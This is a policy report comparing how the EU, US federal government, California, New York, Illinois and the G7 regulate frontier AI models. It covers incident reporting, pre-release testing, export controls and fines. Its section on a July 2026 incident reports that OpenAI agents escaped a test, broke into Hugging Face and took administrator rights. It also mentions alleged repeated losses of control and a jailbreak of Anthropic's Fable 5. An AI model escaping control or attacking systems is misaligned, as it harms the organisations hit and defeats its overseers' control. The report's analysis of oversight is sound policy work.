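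The commitments have since become more specific. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none has been published for reporting incidents.

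### California, New York and Illinois

Binding rules in the US come from the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

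The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The list does not include manipulation of voters, one of the dangers behind the EU's fourth compulsory risk.

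**California's SB 53**, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework covers how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

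Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework, register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for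 later ones.

**Illinois's SB 315**, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties begin later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and warn the police or another safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the agency's costs. The maximum fines are the same as in New York, with an extra $1,000 a day for operating without a valid statement.

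From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must publish and follow a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year whether they comply with the framework rules. The auditor must have proven competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

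A company can reuse most of its California paperwork in the other two states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard. Illinois would also let a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's own rules, provided the regime includes independent audits and the state's emergency agency recognises it as at least equally strict.

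The revenue threshold protects small firms more fully than the EU's reliefs do. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue built the large model, California and Illinois would require a short transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework. The EU would require the whole procedure with somewhat less paperwork. The American approach is cheaper for the start-up but doesn't match the risk, since the model is just as dangerous as it would be if Google had built it. A start-up with the money to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could probably also afford to document how it tests whether the model helps with biological weapons.

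### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) or designation | Safety framework, model report, incident reports | AI Office, and summaries for the public where necessary | Model report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
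| US: Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful breach of the Defense Production Act |
| US: Joint Commitment of 2026 | Signature | Internal controls, external audit | Company's independent board committee | First steps by 31 December 2026 | None |
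| California: SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Framework, transparency report, incident reports | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Framework, incident reports | Public and Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
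| Illinois: SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million revenue for the main duties | As in California, plus an annual audit | Public, emergency agency and attorney general | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| G7: Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisation's own choice | Answers about risk management | Public, through the OECD | None | None |

The EU regime covers the most models. The provider of the medium model would have to meet all the requirements in the first row, but none of those in the three state laws. The EU's maximum fine is also far higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, it would be 3 per cent, or $300 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois.

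### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models escaped from a test and then, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator rights over several computing clusters in under 13 hours. Willison lists the main dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch without realising that the agents were its own. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its models had attacked part of its internal software. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen passwords and keys, and only then realised that both attacks were part of the same incident.

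Under the EU Code, this would most likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting period would run from 20 July, so OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. If the internal attack of 19 July was serious enough on its own, the deadline would have been 24 July. The report would have had to describe the harm, the chain of events, the models involved and OpenAI's response. OpenAI would also have had to update its model report if the incident undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

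It is uncertain whether the duty applied, for two reasons. First, it depends on whether the upper tier included the research model that played the largest confirmed role, which OpenAI used only internally. Second, although the Code sets precise deadlines, the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report at the time, because its powers began only on 2 August. It has since asked OpenAI for details of its safety incidents.

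California's law was in force, but it did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident, which follows California's, shows why. It has four parts:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
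- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The fourth part comes closest to applying, but escaping from a test does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

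If California's law had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it. A 72-hour limit, like those in the New York and Illinois laws, would have ended on 23 July, two days before the EU's deadline. But a shorter deadline only matters if the law covers the incident, and both states use much the same definitions as California. If the same attack happened in January 2027, after their laws take effect, it would probably go unreported there too.

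At the federal level, Biden's order would not have required an incident report, though some of the facts might have emerged in the next quarterly answers. Executive Order 14409 did not require one either. Under the Hiroshima code, OpenAI would have been expected to share information about the incident with others, but could have chosen when.

California had to rely on its general law against unfair business practices. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This is only the state's account,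 but four months after the attack it was suing over information that an EU-style report would have had to contain within days or weeks.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The simplest fix would be to copy the EU's second category and count any serious cyberattack by a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. This would add very little work for careful developers, who would have to investigate such an attack anyway. The states would also learn about failures while the damage is still small, whereas their present definition mostly covers failures that have already led to a death or a disaster.

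### Developers as their own examiners

In all these regimes, the developer does most of the assessing. It chooses the tests, interprets the results, decides how much risk is acceptable and reports on itself. It also loses money if it concludes that a model is too dangerous to sell. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other organisations objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the EU's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

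In the Hugging Face case, a written procedure was evidently not enough to outweigh commercial pressure. OpenAI had signed the Code and endorsed risk assessment in principle. Yet Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

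Defenders of the present system can reply that nobody else could do the work. The developer knows its model best, has the computers to test it, and can start months before release. Regulators also have no agreed limits to impose. There is no figure for how good at virology a model may safely be, as there is for how much weight a bridge can bear. If the Commission had set limits in 2025, it would probably have had to rewrite them within a year.

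This is a good argument for letting developers run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the results mean. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster and allows risk estimates in words such as "moderate". Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the Code. The requirement that a framework be "state of the art" limits this freedom somewhat, but the frameworks written by the same few companies largely define that standard.

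A second reply is that others check the developer's work. In the EU, the AI Office receives the full model report with its random samples, can ask for more, and can now demand access to the model. These powers provide a real check if enough skilled people read the reports. In 2025, the chapter's drafters recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody time to follow developments at the frontier.

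External evaluators are another check. The Code bars providers from retaliating against evaluators who examine a released model under its rules, and providers normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But the provider selects the evaluators for tests before release, and even a formally independent evaluator has a reason not to offend the few developers it depends on for work.

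The Illinois audits address a different part of the objection, because an auditor will check whether a company did what it promised. Such a check might have exposed the hurried testing at OpenAI. But the auditor judges each company against its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily, while one that promises more risks a bad report and a fine if it falls short. The EU's procedure is stronger here, because the AI Office can object to the framework itself.

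Employees can also reveal what a report leaves out. The European Commission has set up a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and laws in California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic risks. Connecticut has adopted similar protections with the same thresholds, according to Wilson Sonsini. Whistleblowing burdens honest developers less than any other check, but it cannot replace routine inspection because it depends on individuals who are willing to risk their careers.

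The most useful addition would be a comparison of companies' risk thresholds. The AI Office already holds the frameworks of the companies that signed the safety chapter, so it can see what threshold each one sets for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It could publish the range without naming companies or revealing dangerous details. Developers would have no new forms to fill in, and a company with unusually lax thresholds would have to explain the difference to the AI Office.

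## Government access to models before release

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. US agencies have tested unreleased models since 2024, always with the developer's agreement. The EU can legally demand access, but it does not routinely test models before release. The G7 has no access procedure, and under its code, organisations arrange their own testing.

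### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers volunteer. It succeeded the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have provided models for testing before release since 2024, and in early May 2026 many other leading developers agreed to do the same. A news summary, *May 6 Roundup* (2026), names Microsoft, Google and xAI as the new participants.

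Besides cyber risks, CAISI examines biological risks, which the classified cyber test in Executive Order 14409 does not cover. But developers can decline to take part, and those with a problem to conceal may be the most likely to do so.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal described earlier to regulate companies instead of models, wanted to build on these agreements. He and Kevin Frazier suggested that developers share with CAISI any model that has materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without Congress having to pass a law. The James Madison Institute cites the idea as an alternative to a regulatory checkpoint, which it expects later administrations would use for political ends.

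De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, a few days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If these reports are right, customers have lost a source of test results other than the seller.

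### The three steps in section 3(b)

Executive Order 14409 added a second route, which involves the security agencies. Section 3(b), as printed in the Federal Register, tells agencies to design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer can take three steps:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
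3. It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The third step is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, the people who run a power grid would like to use it before criminals do. Under another part of the order, agencies could help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models.

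The 30 days in the second step end when trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports often miss this distinction and describe the step as access 30 days before release. If the developer of the large model gives officials access on 1 March and allows them the full 30 days, trusted partners receive the model on 31 March. The order does not say how much later everyone else receives it.

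A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it. The shorter period makes the framework much easier for developers to accept, because a rival can release a better model within three months.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore skip all three steps without violating the order.

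The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows why some critics doubt that the choice is free. On 26 June, more than a month before the framework was ready, OpenAI announced three versions of the model. At the government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of approved partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to the phased launch but said such vetting should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

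The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 announcement, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the think tank believes OpenAI agreed to a delay to avoid the same treatment. The timing is consistent with that explanation. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway to stay on good terms with the government, a large customer and regulator, but in either case it asked for permission and waited for an answer, as a company that needed a licence would.

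The GPT-5.6 delay also came during the stage that the order leaves open, when partners already had the model but the public had to wait another 12 days. De Mooy points out that nobody outside the process knows when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when the time runs out.

### The framework finished in August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been completed by its deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies, including Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement.

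The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only participating companies would receive the details. Stan's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) notes that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, especially for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their account is more detailed than the official documents and differs from the order in one important respect.

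| Question | Official documents | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
| How does it protect the model? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders | Limited staff access, high-security storage and detailed access logs |
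| Who reviews the model? | The NSA director decides whether it is covered, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

If the sources are right about "national security risks", the framework is broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, and could cover biological weapons, which the order omits. However, the sources also told Axios that the framework does not clearly define "national security risks" or "state-of-the-art", which would make it harder for developers to predict whether their models are covered.

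The preference for testing nearly finished models also has a drawback. A developer that learns of a serious flaw a week before launch has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason not to try. Officials still have good reason to wait, because tests of an early version may reveal little about the product customers will use.

### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The group writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

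On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump to demand that the White House publish its AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from across the political spectrum, including the Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may have to withhold some parts, but they want it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

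The lawsuit produced a quick response but little information. In mid-September, the government handed over 132 pages, which told readers almost nothing about the rules, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse
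- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government withheld all 30 records but had to supply an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the entries. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28, totalling 46 pages, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The last is a draft executive order on AI security, dated 24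 May.

The messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September, so officials were approving partners for more than a month before they finished the framework. The messages also show that the third step in section 3(b) is in regular use, although the number of models is not public.

The draft order is the only record the government cites on its legal authority. It contains discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government is withholding it, partly by claiming attorney-client privilege. The public still does not know which law allows officials to approve a company's early customers.

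The government is withholding the framework mainly on the grounds that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It relies on several exemptions, including one for national security that covers only properly classified information. In August, however, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that its being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Either officials classified the document later or some of it was already classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

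### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's rules for access are in Article 92 of the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained from a provider in either tier are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. For the upper tier only, it can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

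If the medium model's report contained surprisingly weak tests for cyberattacks, the AI Office would first ask the provider for more documents under Article 91. It could then begin a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. If doubts remained, it could demand access to the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to do so.

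Article 92 does not specify whether the AI Office's evaluations take place before or after a model's release. The Office could probably request access before release, since the upper-tier duties begin during training, but it does not have to, so a provider can launch a model in Europe that no official has tested. For testing before release, the EU relies mainly on the external evaluators whom providers hire under the Code of Practice.

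Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people to use its powers often. The unit for models with systemic risk is small, and few outside experts can evaluate the most advanced models. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's Digital Services Act is a more encouraging precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, although its early cases led to no fines in the first year.

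In June 2026, the Commission also negotiated an agreement for access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments in April. The Commission's powers under Article 92 did not begin until August, so it needed Anthropic's consent.

In future, the AI Office's access to unreleased models may also depend on the US government. It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the US framework, and the EU declined to comment when Axios asked. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. If the framework restricts such sharing, a US developer might be unable to show the AI Office an unreleased model without breaking its agreement with the US government.

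| Arrangement | Who tests the model | When | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | Commerce Department | Before release | Yes |
| US: section 3(b) | Federal agencies, followed by trusted partners | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it | Yes, on paper |
| EU: Code of Practice | External evaluators chosen by the provider | Before release, with some exceptions | Yes, but it must show that its own measures are sufficient |
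| EU: Article 92 | AI Office or experts it appoints | No fixed time | No |
| G7: Hiroshima code | No government tester | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### How much secrecy the US review needs

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to find out which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model, and some of those organisations will be easier to break into than the developer. They could also see which hospitals and utilities had not yet had a chance to find their own weak points. Details of how the government stores the models would be just as useful to a thief. The government also says it drew the partner lists from confidential customer lists, which developers have a legitimate interest in protecting from competitors.

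De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she argues that governments have long published their rules while keeping their methods secret. US export controls on encryption, for example, used published key lengths, so a company could work out whether it needed permission, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants a public list of the AI abilities that trigger a review, even if the tests for them are classified.

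A developer invited into the process can manage without such a list because it can ask. Others face more uncertainty. The security company that made the tuned copy might have a model that qualifies, but it has never seen the framework and does not know what would happen if it came forward. It may decide that staying quiet is safer, contrary to the purpose of the order.

De Mooy also proposes that a developer be allowed to release its model if the government has not reached a decision by the review deadline. Officials who wanted to restrict the model for longer would have to name the law that allows this and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Publishing rules like these would help developers plan launches and their customers plan purchases, without helping anyone attack a computer.

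The effect on smaller firms is more mixed. The coalition's letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their position. But Axios' sources expect many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the review, so most small developers would avoid its delays, which would burden large companies more.

Small firms have more to lose as customers. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access in August, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A cybersecurity firm that gets a new model a month early can use it to find flaws, win contracts and improve its products before its competitors have access. If the government helps to choose who gets early access, the firms left out should at least be able to find out how to qualify. The administration could publish the criteria and keep the chosen organisations' names secret.

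Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because under the present rules outsiders could not tell a fair process from an unfair one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a government that secretly lets one political party's national committee use the latest models before an election and shuts out the other. It has no evidence that this has happened. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a wider shift is under way, in which governments treat access to advanced models as a security question and take it out of open politics.

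Closed briefings for members of Congress would deal with part of this problem, as they do for intelligence programmes. De Mooy suggests also publishing yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. These figures would also show whether companies were free to refuse, since the reviews are probably not voluntary if every leading developer joins and none ever leaves.

Critics disagree about whether government access before release should be voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order lays the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The James Madison Institute's fear of political abuse is a reason not to make it mandatory, and that fear has become more persuasive since the government began approving partners under rules it has not made public. Article 92 partly addresses both concerns because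 it makes access compulsory and publicly states the grounds for demanding it.

The US administration could partly do this without a new law by publishing the seven-page framework with the sensitive passages blacked out. The administration says that no part of the document can be released separately. That is hard to believe, because the executive order has already made public the length of the review, the agencies involved and the kinds of protection a model should receive.

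## Fines, withdrawals and export controls

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, require it to change the model, and make it withdraw the model from the market. The G7 cannot penalise anyone. The US federal government has no comparable AI-specific powers, but in June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, which shut down two of its models within hours.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

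Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to the government.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagree about the seriousness of the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak and a few minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,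 had them too.

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic has no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the ban on Mythos 5 in a second letter to Anthropic. The company no longer needed a licence to give the model to its own foreign employees, or to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls around 1 July, and both models returned to the market after almost three weeks.

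OpenAI began the limited launch of GPT-5.6, described above, on the day of Lutnick's second letter. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand and told them who the partners were. By that evening, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering their newest models only to customers known to the government, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI because it had agreed to a request.

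If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, a short shutdown was defensible, but a ban on foreigners was a poor way to achieve it. An American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the ban stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not tell its American and foreign users apart. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The exemption of 26 June removed that obstacle, and the department could have included it from the start.

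The government has not published a standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before it acts. Reddie points out that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so requiring perfect safeguards would rule out every useful model. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to label a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. None of this proves that the government acted out of hostility, but without a published standard, neither side had a good way to show whether it had.

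### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, so Anthropic could not safely ignore the letter it received while lawyers debated it.

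Anthropic's models never left its servers, so lawyers have debated whether the export is the models' weights, their answers, or access to the running models. When a customer in Berlin types a question, a computer run by Anthropic works out the answer and sends only that to Germany.

Model weights fit export-control rules best because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on weights would therefore cover foreign engineers at Anthropic with access to them, but not ordinary customers, who never receive them.

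The models' answers do reach customers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing such information could be an export. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the Commerce Department named the two models in its letter, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

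The department's case is weakest on access, which is what it banned. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover them.

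The essay in the Harvard Law Review concludes that access to a model should not count as an export merely because it makes distillation possible. The government could object that distillation lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting its models' capabilities in this way. But the deemed export rule already leaves out object code, the version of a program that computers run, in a similar situation: people can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers write.

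The provisions cited in the letter are also an odd match for the ban. One concerns military-intelligence use by parties from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban also covered Danes and Canadians. The department did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. It also cited a part of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. This part fits the government's concern better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

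Other laws might not have worked either. The Biden administration had created a specific export category for model weights, but BIS withdrew that rule in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials".

Although Rozenshtein calls the legal framework for the letter plausible and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "novel and uncertain", both accept that the export rules cover model weights and doubt that they cover ordinary use of a model. BIS's earlier guidance makes a ban on every foreign customer hard to defend.

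The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls about a week later, leaving a court little time to decide. Such lawsuits are also difficult to win, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers have to rely on narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The law will probably be no clearer for the next company that receives such a letter than it was for Anthropic.

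### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that licensing, a requirement to obtain permission before acting, exists in practice. It cites a "stark contradiction" between the export controls and section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licence.

The contradiction is more political than legal. The disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order, which covers the voluntary framework, and does not change the Commerce Department's older powers over exports. The licence requirement the department imposed on Anthropic applied to exports, so the company could legally have kept serving US citizens without a licence if it had been able to identify them.

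The administration says there is no licensing system. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against one company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. The framework is voluntary, officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch but did not order it to, and most developers have never had to ask the government for anything, all of which supports this account.

But the critics' account is more accurate for the few companies with the most advanced models. The one leading developer reported to have refused such a request had two models shut down for weeks, and OpenAI accepted its delay two weeks after that shutdown began. These are only two cases, but other developers can see from them what might happen if they refuse. The uncertain legal basis of the threat also makes it stronger, because a company could win in court and still lose months of sales.

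In some ways this is worse for developers than a formal licence, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The company and its defenders therefore object more to how the government used its power than to the government having it.

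After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Federal agencies can meanwhile use general laws. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

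### The EU's steps from a conversation to a fine

In the EU, the AI Act itself allows the European Commission to escalate enforcement in steps, under *Article 91*, Article 92 on evaluations, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss tests and safeguards with the provider | No power to compel |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documentation and other information needed to check compliance | Must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
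| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so | Only on the grounds listed in the Act |
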